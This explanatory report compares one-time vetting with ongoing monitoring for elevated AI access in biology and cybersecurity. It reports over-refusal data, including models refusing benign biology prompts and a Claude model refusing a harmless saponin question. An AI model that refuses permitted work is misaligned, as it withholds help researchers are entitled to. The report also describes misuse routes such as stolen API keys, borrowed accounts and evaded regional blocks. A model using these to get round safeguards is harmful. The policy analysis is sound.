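# One-time credential checks versus continuous evaluation for elevated AI access

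## What elevated AI access is and what a check can establish

Elevated access is permission to use an AI model with some of its safeguards reduced or removed. AI companies give it to approved people and organisations, mostly in biology and cybersecurity. Knowledge in these fields can be "dual-use", meaning that what helps a vaccine developer or a network defender can also help an attacker. Before approving applicants, a company checks who they are and why they want access. The check covers only their circumstances at that time, but the access continues afterwards.

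People disagree about whether one check is enough. One view is that a company should check carefully at the start and then rely on the applicant's university or employer to keep watch. Another is that the company should keep re-examining the person for as long as access lasts, as the US government now does with holders of security clearances. A third is that the company should focus on monitoring what the account asks of the model, regardless of who is using it. All three views rest on assumptions about what a check can find out, and it can find out less than the word "vetted" suggests.

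### Why companies loosen safeguards for some users

General safeguards on biology stop a good deal of legitimate research, partly by mistake and partly by design. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. It explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it did this so people in other fields could have the model while work on the safeguards continued. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, detect restricted requests and outputs and divert the request to a less capable model. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut these diversions by about 85%. This mainly helped people asking about lab results or studying for a biology exam. Virologists, toxicologists and molecular designers gained little because Anthropic still diverts their dual-use requests, and it says that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology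 research.

Better classifiers alone probably won't close that gap. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with either could come from a drug company or from someone posing as one, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors exploit this ambiguity. If Anthropic can't tell which from the request, it has to learn something about the person making it. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how Anthropic therefore sells one model under two names, Fable 5.1 for everybody and Mythos 5.1, with more permissive safeguards, for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) applies the same reasoning to security professionals, since the skills they use to find and fix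 a software flaw can also be used to exploit it.

Safeguards can stop harmless work as well as dangerous work. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested 52 models on 542 expert-written prompts. Most of the models answered more than 98% of the 144 prompts that no model should refuse, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. These two were also the best at refusing the dangerous and dual-use prompts, at 96.4% and 95.5%. Their low scores on the harmless prompts exaggerate how often they refuse ordinary biology questions, because the team deliberately included harmless questions on risky subjects and the refusals clustered there. The scores are probably more representative for virologists, who work on risky subjects every day.

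In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models to research a laboratory technique that uses saponin, a soap-like plant compound, to burst the human cells in a patient's sample. An enzyme then destroys the released human DNA, which makes the DNA of any infecting microbe easier to read. They asked how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best in high salt. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models (whose files anyone can download), with grades of 60% to 85% from Quick, a molecular biologist. The test used only one prompt, and Constantinides notes that Claude's sensitivity varies even within the same release, so the result shows that such refusals happen but not how often.

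The saponin refusal was a mistake that a better classifier would fix without anyone having to prove their identity. But for a middle group of topics, including general methods of virus engineering, Marshall and colleagues propose that models refuse the public and answer verified researchers. The check then determines who gets an answer, so an error could deny a legitimate researcher or give the information to someone who should have been refused.

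### Five things a check might establish

A company might want to know five things about an applicant: identity (whether they are the person named on the form), affiliation (their current tie to an institution, such as a job or a supervised research post), purpose (the work they want the access for), competence (whether they have the training to do that work properly), and intent (whether they mean to do harm).

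Credentials bear directly on the first four. A passport largely establishes identity. A letter from the head of the laboratory or an entry in the staff directory establishes affiliation on the day of the check. A grant number or an approved protocol shows that a funder or a safety committee has seen a plan of work. That is good evidence of purpose, although it can't guarantee that later questions to the model will follow the plan. Degrees and publications are evidence of competence.

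Paperwork cannot establish what an applicant intends to do with elevated access. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, an immunology PhD student who could not get elevated access without an institutional account proposed a yearly check. It would consist of a background check, transcripts or grant application numbers, an automatic search for publications, and a questionnaire. The list is sensible, but nearly everything on it confirms that the applicant is a biologist. The background check gives some evidence about intent from past conduct, but only for people whose past contains something to find. The questionnaire could include direct questions about intent, but applicants with a reason to lie would do so.

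Evidence distinguishes two groups of people only to the extent that one group is more likely to have it. A doctorate in virology distinguishes virologists from the general public very well, but not virologists who mean harm from those who don't, since both have the doctorate. Credential checks still reduce risk because they exclude the many people with bad intentions and no training, who may be most of the people worth worrying about. The people who remain are a smaller group, but all are competent, and competence makes a person with bad intentions more dangerous.

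Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes biological research that it cut off. CNN's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports five case studies, some involving possible gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. In one, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts and withheld the names, in part because it was unsure what the researchers were trying to do. They "are working scientists", it wrote, and "We do not assert that they intended harm" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*).

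These scientists evaded Anthropic's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work, so the cases don't test vetting. But Anthropic still couldn't say whether they meant harm, even with evidence of what they had asked Claude to do. A reviewer with a CV and a letter of support has much less evidence for judging an applicant's intent.

### Who would misuse the access

Two sorts of people could do it: an approved person who turns, and an outsider who gets hold of an approved account.

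The outsider may steal the account, borrow it, or obtain it with a false application. Anthropic's misuse report describes criminals who broke into companies and stole their API keys, the strings of characters that identify a paying customer's software to the provider. They used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Re-checking the customer's documents during those weeks would have found nothing wrong, because the customer was genuine. The report also describes an actor who posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector and whom Anthropic links to a Chinese defence manufacturer. An affiliation check is meant to catch this kind of false claim.

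The closest thing to a large sample of approved people comes from an accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who were rating and testing Claude could use it without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors had vetted them, many with screening too weak to stop even the less capable class of attacker that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic thought such an attacker could probably have been hired. It later had a model search all the contractors' messages. Staff read the flagged conversations that could not be explained as testing and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the 50,000, although an automated search can miss things. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models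 outside their assigned work. Overstepping permission in this way is presumably more common than turning to terrorism.

Anthropic assesses that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities not available anywhere else. If that is right, an approved account on the strongest model is worth stealing until free models catch up. Some would say attackers don't need such an account, since DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 of the 398 prompts that Marshall and colleagues think models should refuse to the public. But their test recorded only whether a model gave the substance asked for, not whether the answer was accurate or usable.

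### Person, institution, account and use

"Vetting" covers checks on four things. A company can check the person, through identity documents, career records and background. It can also check the institution. Anthropic has said it manually vets the users it exempts from its classifiers by looking at their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and their information security. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls for its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. These institutional checks reveal whether a laboratory is real and well run, but very little about the people who work in it.

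The two are often mixed, with one person verified on behalf of many. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a discounted subscription for which the company verifies the head of a laboratory, who then adds the other members. The subscription leaves the biology restrictions in place, but if a company ran elevated access the same way, all it would know about a new doctoral student is that a verified professor had added them.

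Checking the account means verifying that the approved person is the one using it, based on which devices sign in, from where, and with which keys. Checking the use means analysing the queries sent from the account and the model's answers. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) separates checks on the person from checks on use in its plan for secure computing environments that would hold hazardous biological data. Researchers would have to pass a strict credential check to get in, and the operators would then monitor usage continuously. The plan includes both because operators can't tell from a researcher's credentials what that person will later ask, and they can tell little about who sent a query that looks harmless.

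### Four timings and one postdoc

A company can check once, when it grants access, with no scheduled repeat. It can repeat some or all of that check at fixed intervals, such as every year. It can check after a specified event, such as a change of employer, which requires somebody to list the events in advance and somebody to report them. Or it can check continuously, which in practice means that automated systems monitor records or usage all the time and pass anything odd to a person, who decides what to do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) refers to continuous checking when it describes monitoring a model in service as a way to turn "static safeguards into ongoing ones".

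A hypothetical case makes the timings easier to compare. A postdoc works on respiratory viruses at a university. In January, an AI company correctly verifies the postdoc's identity, position, project and publications, and grants elevated access. In March, the postdoc leaves the laboratory. In June, the postdoc lets a colleague unknown to the company use the account. In September, after a dispute over credit for the work, the postdoc develops a serious grievance against the old laboratory.

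| Change | Once, in January | Every year | After a specified event | Continuously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the laboratory (March) | Missed | Found the next January, ten months late | Found, if someone reports the departure | Found soon, if the system receives employment records |
| Colleague uses the account (June) | Missed | Probably missed | Found only if an unfamiliar sign-in counts as an event | Possibly found, from sign-ins or a change in the questions |
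| Grievance (September) | Missed | Missed, unless the postdoc admits to it | Found only if it leads to a complaint or threat that someone reports | Found only if it shows in records or in use |

The departure is the easiest change to detect, because it happened on a specific date and the university's personnel office has a record of it. It also undoes more of the January check than it seems to, since the approved project and the supervisor who would have noticed something odd both belonged to the laboratory. More frequent checks help here, since a company that checked every three months would find out in April.

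Checking credentials more often does almost nothing to detect the colleague's use of the account in June. The postdoc's passport and publications are as good as they were in January, so they will pass again. To find the colleague, the company has to look at the account or how it is used, and even then a colleague who works in the same building on similar research questions may be hard to tell from the postdoc.

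The grievance in September is the hardest case. A grievance is a state of mind that may leave no trace until the person acts on it, and most people who have one harm nobody. Continuous checking has the best chance of detecting it, but only if the postdoc files a complaint, makes a threat, or starts asking the model for different things.

The postdoc's departure comes first, so the company has some chance to prevent what follows. If it learns of the departure in March and suspends access, the colleague has no account to borrow in June, and by September the postdoc has only the public version of the model. The company would get no such warning about a postdoc who stays in the laboratory, keeps the password private and develops the same grudge.

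## What AI companies check now, and when they check again

An AI company's access terms determine whether it would hear about a departure like the postdoc's. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer elevated access for biology and seem to do most of their checking before approval. Afterwards they monitor use, and OpenAI also relies on the customer to report changes. Of the two, only Anthropic reportedly has a fixed re-verification interval, the time between checks of the same person or organisation.

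### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic developed this programme with the US government to give scientists the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1. The programme opened in beta in September 2026. Life scientists can now apply through it for the newer Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts for 30 days by default to monitor them for safety.

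Secondary accounts report that Anthropic approves standard use for a whole team, with renewal every year, and high-risk use for a single project, with renewal every six months. Anthropic's product page gives neither period, so both are less certain than the OpenAI terms below. The page also doesn't describe what Anthropic checks at renewal. Anthropic might repeat the whole check or only ask the team to confirm that nothing has changed, which would catch much less.

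If the accounts are right, high-risk approval is both narrower and shorter than standard approval. A laboratory that started a second high-risk project would presumably have to apply again, so Anthropic would learn of the new purpose before the work began. A team with standard approval could change the purpose of its work a month after its check, and Anthropic might not find out for another eleven months unless the change showed up in the team's use of the model.

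A renewal date also means that a team presumably loses its access if it forgets to renew. OpenAI's terms for biology depend on teams to report changes, so a team that forgets to report one keeps its access.

### OpenAI's terms for biology research

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form, with a contract attached, for organisations seeking vetted access to OpenAI's mainline models for biological work. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for the organisation, and describe a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI doesn't list competence among these requirements, presumably because it expects the institution to have judged that when hiring its scientists.

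The customer may use the programme only for the work in its approved application. OpenAI accepts many kinds of work, including vaccine development, genomics, regulatory compliance and supervised teaching. The wording of each application is therefore important, because a laboratory could move from one acceptable kind of work to another that OpenAI hasn't approved it to do.

The customer must tell OpenAI in writing about any material change to the information on the form, and the person who signs promises to do this immediately. The customer must also notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual misuse, unauthorised access, compromise of its access or violation of the terms. Because suspicion is enough, a university can't wait for its own investigation to finish before it reports. Failing to report a change or giving false information is a material breach of the contract.

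OpenAI also asks the customer to warrant, for as long as it takes part, that it has a named person who oversees access to the programme and is responsible for insider threats, meaning the risk that someone with legitimate access will abuse it. The customer must also have a way for staff to report misconduct, for instance anonymously, and "baseline insider risk controls". OpenAI's examples of these controls are periodic access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and separation of duties, which stops one person from holding too many powers over a system.

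In a periodic access review, an administrator goes through the list of people who can use a system and removes those who no longer need it. This is the closest thing in OpenAI's terms to a repeated check on individuals, but the terms give it only as an example of a suitable control and don't specify how often to do it. A university could review its list every month or every three years and call either schedule periodic. The review is also meant to establish only whether people still need access, not whether they are still trustworthy.

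The terms state no expiry date for approval, which appears to last as long as the customer uses the programme and OpenAI allows it. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any point and make continued access depend on them, but the terms set no schedule for re-verification. OpenAI could add one without negotiating, because it can change the terms by posting a new version, which customers accept by continuing to use the programme.

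OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, if it thinks this is necessary for the safety or security of its services or its business. It can also let a customer continue under tighter conditions. If someone uses the customer's credentials in violation of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's liabilities and reasonable legal fees, unless the customer is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this. A university therefore has a financial reason to supervise its researchers well, even if OpenAI never asks to see an access review, because poor supervision could leave it with a large bill.

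OpenAI has a separate Special Access Program for select institutions that already have service agreements with it. They apply through their account representative. Approved institutions get more detailed answers from the models in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons or other acute risks. OpenAI promises to monitor closely for abuse but does not say whether or when approval expires.

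### GPT-Rosalind and its two tiers

For more advanced work, OpenAI has GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained this model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies on controlling who has access as the primary safeguard. Vetting therefore matters more here than in most programmes. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. But OpenAI released it in June 2026 without the automated monitors that block unsafe answers from its flagship models in real time. Without them, OpenAI can only discover afterwards that the model answered a question it should have refused.

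Before approving an organisation, OpenAI reviews its mission, proposed use, governance and ability to control who uses the model. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening, which help OpenAI detect fraudulent applicants. Selected government bodies have a separate route for work such as public-health preparedness and biodefence. All of these checks apply to the institution, and OpenAI relies on the customer to limit access to people with a legitimate need and to end that access when the need ends.

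*GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes OpenAI's two current tiers of access. The lower tier, Discovery, is for everyday scientific work such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. The upper tier, Research, is for frontier biological work and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation approved for Discovery needs a further review by OpenAI before it can use the Research models.

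Discovery has its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than Research, even though Research customers get the more capable models. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the most likely reasons are that it knows more about Research customers from a more thorough review, and that strict monitoring would set off many false alarms on frontier work. If so, OpenAI is treating a thorough initial check as a partial substitute for later monitoring. That is reasonable if the main danger is a fraudulent or careless organisation, but it works less well against an insider at a genuine one.

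Approval covers a particular workspace or product, and one laboratory's approval doesn't extend to everyone with an e-mail address at the same university. Using the model through the API, which lets a customer's own software call it, requires separate approval. If a US university has no enterprise agreement with OpenAI, a laboratory there applies through its head or another designated lead, under an academic plan that excludes the API.

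Inside a large institution, the customer's own administrators add people by entering e-mail addresses or uploading a spreadsheet, then assign each person a role that includes the model. GPT-6 Rosalind Research is off by default for its first two weeks in enterprise workspaces, and both the organisation and the individual user need Research approval. Removing someone can be harder. A person may hold several roles, and if one of them still grants access, switching the permission off in another has no effect. An administrator who removes a departing scientist from the obvious group could therefore leave their access intact.

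After approval, OpenAI looks for misuse using automated classifiers, indicators from the account or organisation, information from the customer and, where available, specialist review. It also seeks to monitor for changes in the customer's circumstances, such as a different use or group of users, an unfixed security problem, or a failure to maintain required access controls. Any of these could prompt OpenAI to ask for information, add monitoring, or restrict or revoke access. This comes close to checking after specified events, but OpenAI can see some events much more easily than others, since a surge of new accounts would show up in its own systems and a change in a laboratory's research plans might not.

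### How the cybersecurity programme compares

Anthropic gives more detail about the checks in its *Cyber Verification Program*. The program had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and investigating attacks. Red Team Access is for authorised teams that attack systems to find their weaknesses. Specialized Access is for high-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for it.

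Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. For Defense Access, businesses go through business verification, individuals show a government identity document, and both describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm might show an accreditation or public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certifications, and a contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is slowing Red Team reviews.

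Some of this evidence has to be recent when the firm applies, but Anthropic states no date by which the firm must show newer evidence, and no interval for re-verifying the people who hold its API keys. It is much stricter about the keys themselves. An organisation applying for Defense Access must attest that it replaces its keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 this tier will allow no long-lived keys. A thief who copied a key would have at most a week to use it, whereas criminals had roughly three weeks with one of the stolen keys in Anthropic's misuse report.

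Anthropic also enforces some conditions automatically. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the elevated access until it is back under. A workspace with the wrong security settings stays inactive until an administrator fixes them. These checks are continuous, but they cover only the account, so somebody still has to tell Anthropic when a tester has been fired.

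Customers can add people without applying again. In the two higher tiers, they may add only members of the team named in the application, and everyone they add must meet the tier's security requirements. Both tiers also require organisations to attest that they do background checks, but Anthropic doesn't specify what the checks should cover or whether to repeat them.

Individuals can apply for Defense Access, so it is more open than OpenAI's biology programmes. The immunology student who couldn't get elevated access without an institutional account could have applied if the subject had been network defence. But an independent researcher has no employer to run access reviews or notice odd behaviour, so Anthropic can only recheck the person itself or monitor what they do. It requires all participants, except some organisations, to let it retain their data.

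Approved users still have limits. In an approval e-mail of September 2026, before the three tiers existed, Anthropic (2026) told a customer that it would keep blocking requests to develop ransomware, whatever the customer's status in the programme. A customer who was blocked while doing approved work could ask for a review. Under the new tiers, Anthropic still blocks some legitimate requests by mistake. The blocking is a nuisance for security professionals, but it also limits what someone approved in error can do. OpenAI had less of this protection when it released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 without real-time blocking.

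### The terms side by side

"Not stated" in the table means the company's public page for the programme doesn't cover the point. The customer's contract may cover it.

| Programme | Who can get approval | What the company verifies | How long approval lasts | What the customer must report | What can end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences researchers and organisations | Not stated | Reportedly a year for a team's standard use, six months for one high-risk project | Not stated | Not stated |
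| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, research purpose | No expiry date stated | Changes to the application; suspected misuse within 24 hours | OpenAI's decision, at its sole discretion |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Organisations, including US university laboratories | Mission, proposed use, governance, control over users | No expiry date stated | Not stated | Misuse, poor security controls, or a material change in use or users |
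| OpenAI: Special Access Program | Select institutions with service agreements | Biosafety and security controls, intended use | No expiry date stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | Organisations, and individuals in the lowest tier | Identity or business registration, security work, and proof of expertise in the higher tiers | No expiry date stated | Not stated | Activity that violates Anthropic's policies, or serving customers without approval |

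Both companies keep the right to review approvals that have no expiry date, so these approvals are not quite one-time checks. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw cybersecurity access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. But this right helps only if something prompts the company to use it, and a researcher whose circumstances change while their questions to the model stay the same may give it no reason to.

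### What would happen to the postdoc

Suppose the postdoc's university has access under OpenAI's biology research terms. When the postdoc leaves in March, the university has to report the departure if the postdoc signed the application or is named in it. If the application describes only the laboratory and its work, one person's departure may not count as a material change. The university itself would then have to notice that the postdoc no longer needs access, which could happen the same day if it links its accounts to its personnel records, or take months if it relies on an occasional access review.

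In June, the colleague's use of the account is unauthorised access, which the university must report within 24 hours of somebody there suspecting it. The postdoc and the colleague both know, but neither has a reason to tell anyone. OpenAI might notice an unfamiliar device before the university does.

Noticing the September grievance is the job of the university's named lead for insider threats. The terms make the lead responsible for monitoring such threats but don't specify which signs to look for. The lead might hear of a dispute over credit through a supervisor or a misconduct complaint, but by September the postdoc has been gone for six months, and a former employer may have stopped paying attention. OpenAI probably wouldn't hear of the grievance, since it is neither misuse nor a change to the application.

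Anthropic reportedly renews access for standard use every year, so it would find the departure no sooner than any other yearly check would. For a high-risk project, the six-month renewal could reveal the departure in July if Anthropic then checks who is still on the team.

### What the companies leave out

OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gives the grounds for revoking access but not how often the company has done so. Anthropic's description of its cybersecurity programme gives target times for decisions, but not how many applicants it approves or how many customers later lose access. OpenAI's biology terms require customers to report misuse within 24 hours, but the public form doesn't show how many customers have used it.

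These numbers would help settle whether one check is enough. If Anthropic refused a noticeable share of teams at their first renewal because members had left or projects had ended, that would be direct evidence that approvals go out of date within a year. If it refused almost none, either little had changed or the renewal was not thorough enough to detect the changes, and no one could tell which until the company described what it checks.

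Counts of misuse reports would be harder to interpret. A university that sends OpenAI no reports for a year may have had no misuse, or it may have failed to notice any. It may also choose not to report a doubtful case, since its researchers could lose their access. The penalties for breach of contract encourage reporting, but they apply only if OpenAI discovers the breach. OpenAI could test the system by asking a sample of customers for their latest access review and comparing the list of users with the staff directory. Its terms already allow it to ask for such documents.

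## The case for checking once and relying on the institution

OpenAI could ask its customers to share their reviews of who has access, but some would say that supervising researchers is the customer's job and that a software company would do it badly. Universities and research companies already hire, supervise and discipline scientists, and know them much better than an AI company can. Very few of those scientists want to harm anyone, but each extra check takes time from all of them, and small or poorly funded laboratories have the least time to spare. On this view, an AI company should carefully check once that an applicant belongs to a well-run institution and leave the rest to the institution.

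### What an employer can see

The head of a laboratory has usually spoken to a new postdoc's referees, and then works alongside the postdoc for years. Colleagues may notice that someone has become bitter or is ordering materials unrelated to the project. The institution can also respond in ways an AI company can't, for example by talking to the person, moving them to other work or taking away their laboratory key.

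Control over lab access matters because a design on a screen can't infect anybody. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) point out in *Know Your Scientist* that most AI tools for biological design have little practical effect until someone tests the results in a lab, which requires an institutional post or a formal collaboration. An institution that controls access to its labs can therefore stop some misuse without knowing anything about a researcher's prompts, but a researcher could still share designs with others or have the DNA made abroad.

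The institution's weakness is that it sees very little of what its researchers ask a model. If a postdoc is angry and their questions drift away from the approved project, the supervisor may know only about the anger, and the AI company may see only the drift. A single check at the start gives them no occasion to combine what they know.

### How vouching would work

Feldman and colleagues propose a way to use the institution's knowledge to decide who gets access to specialised biological design tools. They borrow from know-your-customer rules, which require banks to verify their customers' identities. They argue that nobody can yet reliably predict from a design whether it would be dangerous. A company that can't judge the output has more reason to ask who is requesting it.

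Under their first tier, a researcher applies through their home institution rather than directly to the host, the company or laboratory that runs the tool. The institution confirms the researcher's identity and role, vouches that the proposed use is legitimate, and checks government lists of people and organisations under sanctions or other restrictions. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts and grants access on their approval.

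Each host decides which institutions to trust. It might look for a biosafety committee, federal research funding or a good record of compliance, and it should set stricter requirements for more dangerous tools. A trusted institution can sponsor outsiders, such as visiting scholars and independent researchers, if it vets them and takes responsibility for overseeing them.

A host can cut off an individual who misuses the tool, and it can cut off a whole institution that repeatedly vouches for problem users or fails to deal with misconduct. Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share their exclusion lists, so that an institution excluded by one host can't simply move to another. A university with 300 approved researchers would then have a strong reason to vet the next applicant carefully.

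Feldman and colleagues give the most developed account of institutional vouching for biological AI, but they don't defend relying on a single check. They add two further tiers, which monitor what the tool produces and how each person uses it over time. They write that institutional gatekeeping "cannot function as a complete safeguard on its own", because the institution can't see enough of how the tool is used. They also leave review timelines to each host, so they don't settle whether an institution should ever have to vouch for a user again.

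### Would a university report its own researcher?

The threat of losing standing is effective before approval but less so afterwards. Suppose the university with 300 approved researchers discovers that one of them has misused a model. If it reports the case, it may put the other 299 researchers' access at risk, and with shared exclusion lists it may put their access at risk everywhere. The university might prefer to handle the case quietly.

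A host could reduce this temptation by punishing concealment rather than the incident itself. The rule Feldman and colleagues propose comes close, since it penalizes institutions that repeatedly vouch badly or ignore misconduct, and a university that catches one offender and reports him promptly has done neither. But they also say that any misuse by a sponsored outsider would affect the sponsor's standing, which gives the sponsor less reason to be candid. Under its 24-hour reporting rule, OpenAI does not promise leniency to a customer who comes forward. And a host can punish concealment only if it learns of the incident some other way, most likely from its own records of use.

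Some institutions may not know they have taken on responsibility. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics AI models or computing power, most without loosening safeguards. Two AI-assisted readings found that five to seven of the ten didn't state who was accountable for use or for people added later. Both found that Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, the one clear case of elevated access in the group, shares responsibility with the customer. That is encouraging, but it is only one programme.

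Vouching also depends on the institution wanting to prevent the misuse. Anthropic's misuse report describes a user who built software for suppressing air defences. Anthropic linked this user to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences. Such an institution would presumably have vouched for the work. A list of trusted institutions should keep it out, but Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution to get onto the list.

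### When someone leaves or lends the account

An institution's assurance about a researcher is worth much less once the researcher has left, as with the postdoc who left in March. Programmes often do little to limit this problem, since six of the ten Lavinda examined didn't state how long access lasts.

The best reply is to make access end automatically with employment. The AI company can require researchers to sign in through the university's login system, which the university links to its personnel records. When the personnel office records the postdoc's departure, the university account closes and access to the model ends. The postdoc would lose access ten months sooner than under a yearly re-check, and researchers who stay in their jobs would have nothing extra to do.

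Relying on the institution leaves gaps. Some universities let people keep their accounts for months after they leave, or for life if they retire as professors. An API key can keep working after the login is closed unless someone cancels it separately. A postdoc who moves from a virology laboratory to a plant laboratory at the same university keeps the same login, even though the approved project and the supervisor have changed.

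Automatic removal also changes the argument for a single check. The login system in effect confirms the researcher's affiliation at every sign-in, which leaves identity, training and purpose as the only things the company checks just once. That position is easier to defend, and supporters of the single check lose little by adopting it.

Shared accounts are harder to deal with. Marshall and colleagues list credential sharing among the obstacles to their proposal for verified researchers, along with spoofing and institutions' uneven capacity to monitor users. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* includes multi-factor authentication and, for some data, hardware keys, small devices that a user must have at hand to sign in. These would stop a thief who has only the password, but not an approved user who hands the device to a colleague.

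### How much the rarity of bad actors proves

The evidence that malicious scientists are rare is decent but indirect. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse by the 50,000 contractors who used Claude without its biological filters. The evidence on the other side is five cases of biological research that Anthropic cut off. These don't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic picked the most notable cases it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the five involved Mythos, the model it reserves for vetted users. This is consistent with a good first check keeping most bad actors out, but Anthropic could only report the misuse it had detected.

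If malice is very rare, repeating a credential check is a poor way to look for it. Suppose one of 10,000 approved researchers is malicious, and a yearly check takes two hours of work per researcher. The checks would take 20,000 hours a year, about the working time of ten full-time staff, and would probably still miss the malicious researcher because that person's credentials are genuine.

Stopping there has two problems. First, the harm from a single biological attack could be enormous, so even a small chance of preventing one might justify ten salaries. Second, repeated checks also find common changes, such as finished projects and people who have left. The rarity of misuse is therefore a good argument against investigating every researcher's character each year, but a weak one against asking whether they still work at the institution.

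### How thorough a first check can be

If a company checks only once, the check should be a good one. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out what it might involve. Carter and Butchello wrote the framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts. It sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk, with stricter checks at higher levels. Anyone may use or download a tool at the lowest level.

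| Who qualifies | What the host checks | Enough for online use of | Enough to download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable, legitimate users | E-mail address or phone number; affiliation with a relevant institution or group | Medium-risk tools | Low-risk tools |
| The same, with a reason for access | Also identity, by a call or government document; a link to the scientific community, such as publications; training on misuse, if available | High-risk tools | Medium-risk tools |
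| The same, with a specific project | Also project plans, through grant documents, institutional support or a colleague who knows the work | Not required | High-risk tools |

Carter and Butchello present their checks as examples, not fixed rules. Online users face a lighter initial check because the host can make up for it by monitoring what they do and keeping its safeguards in place.

They set no interval for rechecking approved users. The closest they come is to suggest that people who send unusually many queries could face additional verification. They also count the staff needed to verify users "on an ongoing basis" as a cost, but this may only mean handling new applicants as they arrive. On this evidence, neither defenders nor critics of the single check can claim their support.

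Repeating the check matters little for downloads, because a developer can't take back a copy that a researcher already has. It matters more for online access, which the host can end at any time. Under the strictest check, a host approves someone because a specific project requires the tool. It would be natural for that approval to end with the project, but Carter and Butchello don't say whether it should.

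### Who bears the burden

Feldman and colleagues say that a one-time request through an institution adds little to a researcher's work. Scientists already seek approval for grants, protocols and laboratory work, and most would continue uninterrupted once approved. This is plausible, although they offer no measurements. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument that repeated checks are a serious burden, because a request that adds so little work should be manageable once a year.

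The case for relying on the institution is weaker if the institution is slow. Lavinda, a chemist, had won a 25-seat AI workspace for a research group at a US university whose policy required its IT department to review even free AI tools. The request covered only public or unrestricted scientific information. It produced an automated ticket but no further response for 18 days, and the university still hadn't replied when the study came out. This is one researcher's experience with one office, and it concerned ordinary access, so it shows how a delay can happen but not how often.

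A delay like that would matter much more if it recurred. Lavinda also records a six-month limit on Anthropic's high-risk approvals. If each renewal needed a decision from an office that took 18 days, a laboratory would spend more than a month of every year waiting, and might lose access in the meantime. A large university with a security team and a standing contract could probably renew routinely. At a small college, the scientist would have to follow up with the IT department personally.

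The argument that repeated checks are a burden is strongest for small institutions, but these also do worst when a company relies on institutional reputation. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour established, well-resourced institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Half of the programmes in Lavinda's study accept only certain types of institution. The first customers for OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind included Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher and the Allen Institute, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). IT Brief UK reported that only enterprise customers in the US could qualify at launch. OpenAI has since opened a route for US university laboratories and, as CFOtech US reported, added the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk. A yearly check would take a small laboratory in Nairobi a few hours, but the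 laboratory would get no access at all if no company recognised its institution.

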